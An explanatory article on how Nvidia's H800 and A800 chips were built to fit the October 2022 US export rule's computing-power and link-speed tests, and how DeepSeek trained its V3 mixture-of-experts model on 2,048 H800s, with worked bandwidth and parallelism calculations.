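# Nvidia's H800 export chips and how DeepSeek trained a frontier model on them

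## How GPUs share the work of training a model

The H800 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the computing in AI. Nvidia made it for Chinese customers after the United States limited exports of AI chips in October 2022. It matches Nvidia's H100 in the arithmetic that AI uses, but its links to other chips run at less than half the speed. The slower links should slow training most when many chips train one large model together. The Chinese company DeepSeek still trained one of the leading models of its day on 2,048 H800s.

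That model, DeepSeek-V3, came out in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat the other openly available models of the time and did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also explains how the company split the model across its chips. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the data traffic of training, notes that developers often omit this information.

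### Training and inference

A language model is a stack of layers, and most of the work in each layer is multiplying the incoming numbers by large matrices of parameters, also called weights. Training adjusts these parameters in repeated steps. In the forward pass, text runs through the layers from first to last, and the model produces a probability for each possible next token at every position. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for each parameter, which measures how a small change in that parameter would change the prediction error. In the weight update, an algorithm called the optimizer then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

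For most of its training run, V3 processed 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 63 million tokens, before each update. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers on the project's hardware, reports a measured time of about 20 seconds for one such step. The run covered 14.8 trillion tokens, so the cluster made well over 200,000 updates.

Inference, the use of the finished model, involves a forward pass but no backward pass or weight update. The model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefilling), then generates its answer token by token (decoding). Each new token requires another pass through all the layers, because the model needs the previous token to compute the next. Decoding therefore handles one token at a time for each user, while training processes millions in parallel.

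### Why one GPU is not enough

The first limit on training a large model with a single GPU is memory. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a free online book on training with many GPUs, estimates that a common setup needs 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and the optimizer's running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters then needs 112 GB, but an H100 has only 80 GB. At the same rate, V3 would need about 10.7 terabytes, the memory of more than 130 H100s. DeepSeek needed somewhat less because it stored some of these numbers in fewer bits. Training also requires memory for activations, the intermediate results saved from the forward pass for use in the backward pass.

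Developers also split training across GPUs to save time. The main part of V3's training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, which would be about 300 years on a single H800 but was a little under two months on 2,048. That cluster was small by the standards of large developers. Meta used 16,000 GPUs for Llama 3.1 405B, according to *RAPID-LLM* (2025), a paper on predicting the performance of such systems, and Zhao and colleagues mention other clusters with tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips.

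How well a cluster does depends on three speeds of the GPU. One is arithmetic: an H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on BF16 numbers, a 16-bit format, according to *How To Scale Your Model*'s chapter *All About Rooflines*, part of an online textbook from Google DeepMind. Another is access to the chip's own memory, 3.35 terabytes per second. The last is the speed of the links to other chips. For each of them, the time a job needs is simply the amount of work divided by the speed:

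- computing time = operations ÷ operations per second
- transfer time = bytes ÷ bytes per second

A chip that can compute and transfer data at the same time finishes a job in the time the slower step takes, rather than the sum of both. Perfect overlap therefore saves at most half the time, which happens when the two steps take equally long.

Training and decoding strain different parts of a chip because an H100 can do almost 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. In training, the GPU reads a matrix once and applies it to thousands of tokens, so memory reads don't hold it back. In decoding for a single user, it does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it reads, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. An operator can serve many users together with each reading of the weights, and arithmetic becomes the limit when the GPU processes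 roughly 300 tokens at once. But each conversation also has its own stored record of earlier tokens (the KV cache), which the GPU must read again for each new token, and Zhao and colleagues identify memory access as the primary bottleneck in that step.

### Nodes, NVLink and InfiniBand

DeepSeek's cluster had 256 nodes, or servers, each with eight H800s. Within a node, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own fast link, and through switch chips called NVSwitch. The switches let all eight GPUs communicate at full speed at once. Nvidia gives that speed as 900 GB/s for an H100-class GPU.

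Data travels between nodes over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. Its network cards can read from and write to GPU memory directly, so the data can bypass the server's main processor and operating system. DeepSeek fitted every node with eight InfiniBand cards, one per GPU, each running at 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s. The network design could support up to 16,384 GPUs, but DeepSeek installed far fewer, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints".

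Nvidia's specifications and the export rule both add together the bandwidth in a link's two directions, so the H100's 900 GB/s and the H800's 400 GB/s for NVLink are two-way figures. How long a transfer takes depends on the one-way bandwidth, which on the H800 is 200 GB/s, of which DeepSeek could achieve about 160. The 50 GB/s for InfiniBand is already a one-way figure, so on paper NVLink is four times as fast as InfiniBand in this cluster, not eight times, as comparing 400 with 50 would suggest. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a ratio of 3.2, from 160 and 50. Zhao and colleagues give about four, because they use an effective 40 GB/s for InfiniBand to allow for small messages and delays.

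Both links are slow compared with the GPUs' arithmetic. An H800 can do about 5,000 operations in the time it takes to send one byte to another GPU in its node, and about 20,000 in the time it takes to send one over InfiniBand. An H100 with its full NVLink could do about 2,200 operations per byte sent within the node. These ratios matter more when the work is divided in a way that requires GPUs to exchange more data.

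### Four ways to divide the work

**Data parallelism** gives every GPU, or every group of GPUs, a complete copy of the model and a different share of the text. After the backward pass the copies have different gradients, so the GPUs perform an all-reduce, which adds the gradients together and gives each copy the total. All copies then make the same update and stay identical. The gradients take up as much space as the model, but they are exchanged only once per step, and much of the exchange can happen while the backward pass is still processing earlier layers. InfiniBand is usually fast enough. DeepSeek used a variant called ZeRO-1, which divides the optimizer's numbers across the copies so that no GPU has to store them all.

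**Pipeline parallelism** assigns successive layers to different GPUs. DeepSeek split V3's 61 layers into 16 stages. Each stage sends its activations to the next, and gradients return the same way in the backward pass. These messages are modest in size and go to a single neighbour, so they too can cross between nodes. The drawback is idle time, called the bubble, since the last stage has nothing to do until the first piece of work reaches it. Engineers reduce the bubble by splitting the batch into micro-batches that move through the stages one after another. According to Hugging Face's book, the idle time for simple schedules is (*p* − 1)/*m* of the working time, where *p* is the number of stages and *m* the number of micro-batches. For 16 stages and 64 micro-batches, that is 15/64, or 23%.

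**Tensor parallelism** splits the matrices within each layer. Each GPU multiplies by its own slice and gets a partial result, and the GPUs must add these results together in an all-reduce before the layer can continue. This happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. The next calculation needs the sum, so it is hard to give the GPUs other work while they wait. In Hugging Face's experiments, spreading tensor parallelism over two nodes instead of one typically reduced performance by around 43%, compared with 14% for pipeline parallelism in a similar test. The usual practice is to keep tensor parallelism within a node, on NVLink, and *pretraining llms* (2026), a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, still recommends this. DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, which depends more than the other methods on NVLink, the link Nvidia slowed down for the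 H800.

**Expert parallelism** requires a type of model called a mixture of experts. Each layer of an ordinary ("dense") model has two parts: attention, in which a token takes in information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Every token uses all the parameters of both. A mixture of experts replaces the single large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. V3 uses this design in every layer except the first three. Each of these layers has 256 such experts, eight of which process any given token, plus one shared expert that processes every token.

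Using only some of the experts for each token greatly reduces the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues report that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with fewer total parameters. It doesn't reduce the memory needed, because every expert will be used by some token and the GPUs have to hold them all. Expert parallelism therefore places the experts on different GPUs. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 GPUs in eight nodes, with four experts on each GPU.

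Tokens then have to be sent to their experts. In an all-to-all exchange called the dispatch, every GPU sends tokens to many others. After the experts process them, a second exchange, the combine, returns the results. The backward pass needs two more exchanges. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) shows with a simple estimate that spreading the experts over still more GPUs adds little to the amount of data sent, because each token still goes only to its chosen experts. However, more of the traffic then goes over InfiniBand instead of NVLink.

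Avesani and colleagues work out the size of these messages for a very small model, similar to GPT-2 with its 128 million parameters, on eight GPUs that each process 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time. (In the pipeline and tensor cases the eight GPUs process one such batch together, and the expert case assumes one expert per token.)

| Method | What the GPUs send | How often | Size in the example | Usual link |
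|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients of the whole model | Once per update | 256 MB | InfiniBand between nodes, NVLink within them |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations to the next stage, gradients back | Once each way per batch | 50 MB each way | Often InfiniBand |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results within a layer | Four times per layer | 50 MB each time | NVLink |
| Expert parallelism | Tokens to their experts, results back | Four times per mixture-of-experts layer | 44 MB each time | NVLink and InfiniBand |

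How often the GPUs exchange data matters more here than the size of each message. In the tensor-parallel example, the GPUs compute for only 1.5 milliseconds between all-reduces in the forward pass. A common way to carry out an all-reduce is to pass pieces of the data around a ring. With eight GPUs, each one sends 2 × 7/8 of the message, or 88 MB. To finish that in 1.5 milliseconds, each GPU would have to send data at almost 60 GB/s, which is more than one of DeepSeek's InfiniBand cards can carry but well within the capacity of even the H800's NVLink.

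Large training runs combine several of these methods. DeepSeek combined pipeline, expert and data parallelism, which kept demand on NVLink low but put heavy all-to-all traffic on InfiniBand.

### One token in one layer

Suppose the experts of one layer are on two nodes, A and B, instead of V3's eight, and the GPUs in each node are numbered 0 to 7. GPU 3 of node A has just finished the attention part of the layer for a token, which is now a list of 7,168 numbers. The router scores the experts for this token. Of the eight best, three are in node A and five are on GPUs 1, 4 and 6 of node B.

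Copies for the experts in node A go directly over NVLink. For node B, GPU 3 sends one copy over InfiniBand to the GPU with the same number there, which forwards it over NVLink to GPUs 1, 4 and 6. The token therefore crosses InfiniBand, the slower network, only once, although five experts there process it. DeepSeek sends the token in FP8, a format with 8 bits per number, so the copy is about 7 KB.

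The experts' results return by the same route. In node B, they go over NVLink to GPU 3, which adds them together and sends the sum, a list of 7,168 numbers, back over InfiniBand. This time the numbers are in BF16 for precision, and the list takes up 14 KB. In node A, the token's home GPU adds this list to the results from its own node's experts, the output of the shared expert, and the numbers the token had before it went to the experts. The next layer can then begin.

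At 50 GB/s, sending one token to another node over InfiniBand takes about 0.14 microseconds, and returning the result takes about 0.29. In a test of its exchange software, DeepSeek had each GPU process 4,096 tokens at once. If every token has to go to one other node and back, the transfers take about 1.8 milliseconds. The backward pass repeats the exchange with gradients, and V3 has 58 layers that do this exchange.

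## The October 2022 rule and the chips built to fit it

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its leading AI chip, the A100, or the forthcoming H100 to China (including Hong Kong) or Russia. AMD, another American chip designer, reported a similar restriction. According to Fortune (2022), officials told Nvidia they were concerned that its products could end up in Chinese or Russian military equipment. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of sales to China that quarter were at risk.

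The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, can require a single company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) explains that BIS may do this when it sees an unacceptable risk of military use, but rarely does. According to a follow-up filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*, the government soon let Nvidia continue developing the H100 and support A100 customers until 1 March 2023.

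Besides the two named chips, Nvidia needed a licence for any future chip "achieving both peak performance and chip-to-chip I/O [input/output] performance" at or above thresholds roughly equal to the A100's, according to its filing, as reproduced by Converge Digest. Nvidia therefore knew by the end of August, six weeks before the public rule, that the government would judge its chips on both their computing power and the speed of the links between them.

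### The two tests

BIS released the rule on 7 October 2022, and its controls on AI chips took effect on 21 October. They applied to every seller, including foreign companies that relied on American technology. BIS would review most licence applications under a "presumption of denial", so the licence requirement was close to a ban for Chinese buyers.

Entry 3A090, near the end of the notice, defines the chips that needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) set two conditions:

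- **transfer rate:** 600 GB/s or more, adding both directions of all inputs and outputs
- **computing power:** trillions of operations per second × bits per operation = 4,800 or more

The transfer rate covers data going to or from any other chip except "volatile memories", which lose their contents when the power is off. It therefore excludes traffic between a GPU and the fast memory packaged with it. If that traffic counted, the 600 GB/s threshold would have meant little, since an H100 exchanges 3,350 GB/s with its own memory. The rate does include traffic over NVLink and over PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of its server.

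A chip reaches the computing threshold with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If it supports several formats, BIS uses the one with the highest product of speed and bit length, which later versions of the rule call total processing performance (TPP). BIS takes the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, but ignores the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in a matrix.

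A chip needed a licence under this entry only if it met both conditions, so a designer could avoid the requirement by lowering either property enough. A chip with 599 GB/s of link bandwidth would not have needed a licence under it, whatever its computing power.

Entry 3A991.p in the same notice, by contrast, covers chips that have either a computing speed of 8 trillion operations per second or more, or a transfer rate of 150 GB/s or more. But this lower tier restricts exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea for anti-terrorism reasons, and it did not stop ordinary sales to China.

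### The sums for each chip

The table applies both tests to the server versions of Nvidia's chips, using the company's specifications. It includes the V100, from 2017, because American officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on it.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | NVLink (GB/s) | PCIe (GB/s) | Total links (GB/s) | Licence needed for China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
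| V100 | 125 | 2,000 | 300 | 32 | 332 | No |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 64 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 64 | 464 | No |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 128 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 128 | 528 | No |

BIS evidently set both thresholds to cover the A100. Its NVLink bandwidth alone is exactly 600 GB/s, and its TPP is only 4% above the threshold. The H100 is far above both.

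The H800, at 528 GB/s, came closer to the limit than the A800, but Nvidia could have brought either chip closer. NVLink on both generations consists of separate 50 GB/s links, and eight of them provide 400 GB/s. An A800 with ten links would have totaled 564 GB/s, and an H800 with nine would have totaled 578 GB/s. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* raised the possibility that Nvidia had left the gap so it could sell a 500 GB/s version the next year. Nvidia released no such version before the rule changed and has not explained the choice.

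Nvidia could also have made the A100 pass the other test by lowering its TPP. A GPU does its arithmetic in many similar processor blocks, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and the A100 has 108 of them. Switching off five would have cut its TPP to about 4,760, and Nvidia could then have sold it in China with its full NVLink speed. The H100 would have had to lose about 70% of its computing power to pass the same test, so slower links were the only practical way to sell a chip of that generation with most of its computing power intact.

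As a result, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 but not the A100, even though the H800 had more than three times the AI computing power. The H800 also had about eight times the computing power of the V100, and faster NVLink.

### What Nvidia changed and what it left alone

The A800's NVLink ran at 400 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s on the A100. eeNews Europe took the A800 figure from a specification posted by Omnisky, a Chinese distributor. The A800 was otherwise essentially an A100, as AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* also describes it.

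Nvidia was less open about the H800, declining in March 2023 to tell Reuters how the chip differed from the H100. A source in the Chinese chip industry said the main change was a transfer rate "about half" that of the H100, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. The actual cut was slightly larger, at 56%.

Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers (FP64), from as much as 67 trillion operations per second to about 1 trillion. Scientific simulations often need this precision, but language models don't. The cut didn't affect the chip's results on the tests in entry 3A090, because TPP depends on a chip's best format. It makes more sense as a response to a separate part of the rule, on supercomputers, though Nvidia has not confirmed this. DeepSeek's engineers, Zhao and colleagues, say Nvidia made both cuts to comply with regulations.

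The supercomputer rule required a licence for chips and other items going into very large machines in China, even if the chips passed the tests in 3A090. *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* (Kendler, 2022) gave the threshold as 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64 bits within a specified physical volume. Reaching that threshold would take about 1,500 H100s or about 100,000 H800s.

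In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the cluster DeepSeek used for V3 was "likely in breach" of this rule, as quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The cluster's 2,048 H800s reach only about 2 petaflops at 64 bits, but the rule has an alternative threshold of 200 petaflops at 32 bits. The cluster reaches about 137 petaflops with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and about 1,000 with TF32, a faster format that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them at lower precision. On these figures, the accusation holds only if TF32 counts as 32-bit arithmetic.

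Nvidia kept almost everything else that matters for AI the same. The H800 matches the H100's speed in the 16-bit and 8-bit formats, and its memory is just as large and fast. Its PCIe connection is also unchanged, at 64 GB/s in each direction, which is enough for a 50 GB/s InfiniBand card to run at full speed.

The 600 GB/s limit applied to the GPU, and InfiniBand cards are separate products, so the network between servers could be as fast as in an H100 cluster. The cap on link speed slowed only the traffic between GPUs inside a server. Nvidia needed licences to sell networking products to certain Chinese customers and for certain uses, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2023), but DeepSeek's cards were as fast as those in Nvidia's own H100 servers.

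### Why the government tested link speed

BIS wanted to restrict the chips that China could use in AI data centres and supercomputers without stopping sales of every powerful processor. In its notice, BIS cited military uses of AI for planning, logistics and surveillance, and of supercomputers for designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. AI data centres and supercomputers both combine many chips that have to exchange data as they work.

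Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, presented the link test as a way to narrow the rule. She said it covered only chips above a very high computing threshold that were "also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". She added that, to reduce the effect on trade, BIS had limited the measures to the items of greatest concern. But she also cited a recent statement of the wider policy by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, who said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips rather than stay a fixed distance ahead.

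Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave a similar explanation at the time. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, he wrote that the government was targeting chips meant for networks of many processors and would still let China buy powerful chips that work in individual machines, such as game consoles.

A rule that covered the A100 based on computing power alone would also have covered Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in October 2022. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 5,285, which is higher than the A100's. But the October 2022 rule also tested link speed, and it did not cover the RTX 4090 because the card has no NVLink and its PCIe connection carries only 64 GB/s. When the government dropped the link-speed test a year later, the new rule covered the RTX 4090 along with the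 data-centre chips.

Officials had little faith that they could instead separate military from civilian buyers. Allen cites China's National University of Defense Technology, which the United States cut off from Intel's best processors in 2015. The university kept getting them through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. A rule based on a chip's properties can work without identifying the final user, as long as the manufacturer can't change those properties cheaply.

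### How Nvidia produced the chips so quickly

In late September 2022, before the rule was published, the Chinese outlet Caixin reported that Nvidia was looking at alternatives for its Chinese customers. Nvidia said these would meet most needs in China, according to TechNode (2022). In early November, Nvidia confirmed the A800 to Reuters and said the chip had gone into production "in Q3". The company declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department, according to Euronews (2022), which carried the Reuters story.

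Even if "Q3" meant Nvidia's fiscal quarter, which ended on 30 October, production began no more than about nine weeks after the August letter. That is too little time to design a new chip and hardly enough to manufacture one from scratch, so Nvidia must have started from its existing A100.

Allen later published an account of how Nvidia did this in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Advanced chips nearly always come out of the factory with some defects, so designers include spare parts and tiny electrical fuses. The manufacturer can blow a fuse to disconnect a faulty part and still sell the chip. Industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links without reducing their processing power. The later H800 involved some minor redesign.

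The fuses also help explain why Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit. Entry 3A090 covers chips that "have or are programmable to have" a transfer rate of 600 GB/s, so a limit that customers could remove with new software would not have kept the A800 outside the rule. HotHardware compared the A800's restriction to Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate, which made some gaming cards worse at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had found software workarounds for that restriction, but a blown fuse is a physical change to the chip and is much harder to reverse.

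Government sources told CSIS that American officials knew the rule would block the A100 and H100, and assumed that China would have to make do with the V100. The officials had also considered that Nvidia might develop a chip that exceeded only one of the two thresholds, but they thought this would take the usual several years. Their mistake lay more in their understanding of the hardware than in the wording of the rule. They believed that Nvidia would have to design a new chip to change link speed separately from computing power, when it could do so on chips it had already made.

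These accounts come from unnamed sources, some of whom had reason to defend their own decisions. But the A800's quick release supports the part about the fuses, and Allen's October 2022 article suggests that people outside government were also surprised. He noted that a chip had to meet both conditions, yet concluded that high-end AI chips "can no longer be sold to any entity operating in China".

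Officials seem to have recognised the problem quickly. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim write in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that the Commerce Department realised its mistake a month after issuing the rule, which would be about when the A800 became public. Former officials told CSIS that it was clear inside the government by December 2022 that continued sales would defeat the policy's purpose. Both dates are before Nvidia announced the H800 and well before most H800 sales, but the government did not change the rule until October 2023.

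### A year of legal sales

Chinese server makers were already advertising products with the A800 when Nvidia confirmed the chip in November 2022. The H800 followed in March 2023, and Reuters reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it. Legal sales of both ended on 23 October 2023, after about a year for the A800 and about seven months for the H800. The government had announced new limits a few days earlier, based on chips' computing power instead of the speed of the links between them, and then told Nvidia that the limits applied immediately to its main data-centre chips, according to Nvidia's *2024 annual report* (2024).

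In early 2023 Nvidia warned investors that Chinese customers might not want its alternative products. They bought the two chips in large quantities, though Nvidia has not published separate sales figures for them. CSIS puts Nvidia's total disclosed sales to China from the end of October 2022 to the end of October 2023 at more than $9 billion. This figure gives only a rough idea of the chips' sales, because it includes products rarely used for AI and Nvidia records revenue by billing location.

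CSIS cites reporting by The Information, a technology news site, that the A800 and H800 performed so similarly to the originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were available. By early 2024, after sales had ended, industry sources were describing large operations to smuggle H100s into China.

Nvidia's legal sales to China fell sharply once the new rule applied. Fortune (2024) reported that China had accounted for as much as 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but only a mid-single-digit percentage in the quarter that ended in January 2024. Colette Kress, the company's chief financial officer, said that the US government had not granted it a licence to ship the restricted products there. Nvidia had already begun shipping China other chips that did not need a licence.

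## What slower links cost in training

How much the H800's slower links hurt training performance depended on how buyers divided the work. The slower links fully affected tensor parallelism, which relies on NVLink, but did not affect methods that send their data between nodes.

### The traffic the cut missed

Data parallelism and pipeline parallelism can both run over InfiniBand, which the cut did not affect. DeepSeek installed eight 400 Gb/s network cards per node, as a buyer of uncut chips would have, although Zhao and colleagues describe the cards as compensation for the slower NVLink. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model trained on H200s (H100s with more memory), lists eight cards of the same speed per node.

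For some Chinese companies, an H800 cluster even brought a much faster network. *FLUX* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2024) describes clusters used at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Each A100 node had four 200 Gb/s network cards, while each H800 node had eight 400 Gb/s cards. The H800 nodes had four times the network bandwidth and three times the computing power, but their NVLink was a third slower.

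Data parallelism takes little time over InfiniBand. Suppose each GPU holds 32-bit gradients for two billion parameters, or 8 GB. In a ring all-reduce among many copies of the model, each GPU sends almost 16 GB, which takes 0.4 seconds at 40 GB/s, the speed DeepSeek assumes for each network card. One training step of V3 took about 20 seconds, so this exchange would add 2% even if the GPUs did no other work during it.

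Expert parallelism uses both kinds of link, but in DeepSeek's cluster InfiniBand was the tighter limit.

### Splitting a layer over eight GPUs

A rough calculation shows how the cut affected tensor parallelism. A dense layer of width *d*, which represents each token as a list of *d* numbers, has about 12*d*² parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, for a total of 72*d*² operations per token. If the layer is split over eight GPUs, each does 9*d*² of them.

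In each of the layer's four all-reduces, the GPUs add up a list of *d* numbers for every token, as *ATP* (2023), a paper on tensor parallelism, also sets out. At two bytes per number the list takes up 2*d* bytes, and in a ring of eight each GPU sends 2 × 7/8 of that, or 3.5*d* bytes. Four all-reduces make 14*d*. For each token, then:

- computing time = 9*d*² ÷ operations per second
- communication time = 14*d* ÷ bytes per second

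V3's width is 7,168, which gives 462 million operations and about 100 KB. A dense layer of this width has 617 million parameters, close to the roughly 600 million that V3 uses per token in an average layer. The example is therefore about the right size for V3, even though V3's layers are built differently.

The calculation assumes that each GPU does 500 trillion operations per second, about half its BF16 peak. It also assumes that NVLink reaches 80% of its one-way specification, as DeepSeek found on the H800, and that InfiniBand reaches 40 GB/s. It leaves out the delay in starting each message and the work of comparing tokens with each other in attention, which adds arithmetic but no traffic. Computing then takes 0.92 microseconds per token on either chip.

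| Link used | One-way speed (GB/s) | Communication time (µs) | Communication ÷ computing | Total, no overlap (µs) | Total, perfect overlap (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 NVLink | 360 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| H800 NVLink | 160 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 0.92 |
| InfiniBand | 40 | 2.51 | 2.7 | 3.43 | 2.51 |

If the GPUs wait for every exchange, the H800 needs 29% more time than the H100 for the same layer. That is a large slowdown, especially over a two-month run, but it doesn't make tensor parallelism impossible. The H800's NVLink was still about four times as fast as the network between nodes, and splitting the layer across nodes would more than double the H800's time.

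An H800 that could always compute and communicate at the same time would finish as fast as an H100, because on both chips communication takes less time than computing. If the communication went over InfiniBand instead, the GPU would spend most of its time waiting, even with perfect overlap.

But such overlap is hard to achieve in tensor parallelism. *Domino* (2024), which proposes a way to do it, found that communication took between 22% and 47% of each iteration in ordinary training of GPT-3 and Llama 2 models, even with fast links. The H100 row in the table corresponds to 23%.

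For a group of *N* GPUs, the ratio of communication to computing is 2(*N* − 1)*F* ÷ 9*dB*, where *F* is operations per second, *d* is the width of the layer and *B* is bytes per second. A developer with H800s could reduce the ratio to 0.29, about what the H100 has with eight GPUs, by splitting each layer over four GPUs instead of eight, though each GPU would then have to hold twice as much of the layer. Wider layers also lower the ratio. GPT-3's are 12,288 wide, which would give a ratio of 0.40 on eight H800s.

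Faster arithmetic raises the ratio of communication time to computation time. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication in FP8, which in theory doubles the speed. If the GPUs still exchanged their sums in BF16, the ratio would rise to 1.36 on the H800, compared with 0.60 on the H100. Even perfect overlap could then no longer hide all of the H800's traffic.

The same 400 GB/s limit hurt the A800 far less, because the A800 has less than a third of the H800's computing power. Under the same assumptions, its ratio is 0.21, compared with 0.14 for the full-speed A100, and it would lose only about 6% without overlap. By this measure, the A800's links were better matched to its computing power than the full-speed H100's were. Nvidia's later chips have moved somewhat toward the H800's ratio, without any export rule requiring it. *Comprehensive Performance Modeling and System Design Insights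 for Foundation Models* (2024) lists the B200, from the generation after the H100, at 2,500 trillion operations per second with 900 GB/s one-way, which gives a ratio of 0.38.

### Why DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism

Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it is inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. DeepSeek still uses it selectively in inference, where splitting a layer across GPUs shortens the wait for each token. When V3 came out, DeepSeek served it on H800s with the attention part of each layer split across four GPUs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* notes that the small group limits communication overhead.

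The same report explains the training decision slightly differently. It calls tensor parallelism "costly" without mentioning the H800's links, and says that careful memory savings made it possible to train without it. Layers are usually split across GPUs to save memory. V3 also needed tensor parallelism less than a dense model of its size would, because expert parallelism already spread most of the parameters over 64 GPUs. Each expert has an inner width of only 2,048, so an eight-way split would leave slices 256 wide, and GPUs tend to multiply small matrices less efficiently.

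Developers with full-speed links have also left out tensor parallelism. SK Telecom, a South Korean company, did so when it trained its mixture-of-experts model A.X K1 on up to 1,536 H200s, because the GPUs had enough memory without it, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same decision for the model's successor, trained on 512 B200s. For that model, the company used NVLink for the traffic between experts instead, and kept all of it inside each eight-GPU node.

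So DeepSeek might well have trained V3 without tensor parallelism even on H100s. The slower NVLink was a good reason to avoid the method, but if DeepSeek would have avoided it anyway, the 29% in the calculation overstates the cut's effect on this run. However, SK Telecom could do without tensor parallelism more easily than DeepSeek, because an H200 has 141 GB of memory and an H800 only 80 GB.

The slower links mattered more for dense models, which have no experts to spread over the GPUs. Nvidia trained its dense model Nemotron-4 340B on 6,144 H100s using tensor parallelism, with every layer split over eight GPUs, and K2-V2's developers also used tensor parallelism. A Chinese company that wanted to copy Nvidia's setup on H800s would have had to accept slower training, overlap the communication with computation, or split each layer over fewer GPUs.

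### What tests have measured

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of H800s and H100s using the same model and software. The closest work is by Chang and colleagues, who compared H800s with A100s. They trained GPT-3 175B and Llama 2 70B on clusters of 128 GPUs, with eight-way tensor parallelism inside each node.

On the A100s with NVLink, communication for tensor parallelism took about 8% to 11% of training time. The formula above predicts 8% for GPT-3 and 11% for Llama 2, whose layers are 8,192 wide, so it seems to describe the A100 with its full-speed link well. For the H800, it predicts 28% and 37%. Chang and colleagues also found a higher share on the H800 and attributed it to the chip's faster computing. That explains most of the increase, but the slower link adds to it.

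The researchers' own software, Flux, breaks each matrix multiplication into small tiles and sends the results of one tile while the GPU computes the next. In tests of single operations on the H800, Flux hid between 37% and 93% of the communication time, and 72% on average. If a developer could hide 72% on both the H800 and the H100, then under the formula the H800's disadvantage for these two models would fall to 6–9%, from 19–26% with no overlap.

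The results for full training runs are harder to interpret. Flux made training on the H800s at most 1.10 times as fast as Megatron-LM, a widely used training program from Nvidia, and training on the A100s 1.04 to 1.05 times as fast. If Flux also hid 72% of the traffic in the full H800 runs, that traffic took only about 13% of the training time without Flux, much less than the formula predicts. Or Flux may have hidden less of the traffic in full runs than in the tests of single operations.

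Flux could also split a layer across 16 GPUs in two nodes, where part of the traffic has to cross the slower network. In that setup, it hid at most 56% of the communication time on the H800s.

There is more evidence for the A800. *Hiding Communication Cost in Distributed LLM Training via Micro-batch Co-execution* (2024) reports that Megatron-LM reached 60% and 52% model FLOPs utilization (MFU) on A800s in two tests. MFU is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful work on the model. Tensor-parallel communication within the node took only 10% of the time, compared with 29% on a cluster of A40s, a weaker GPU with slower connections. The 10% is within the range ByteDance measured on A100s with full-speed links, although the two teams trained different models.

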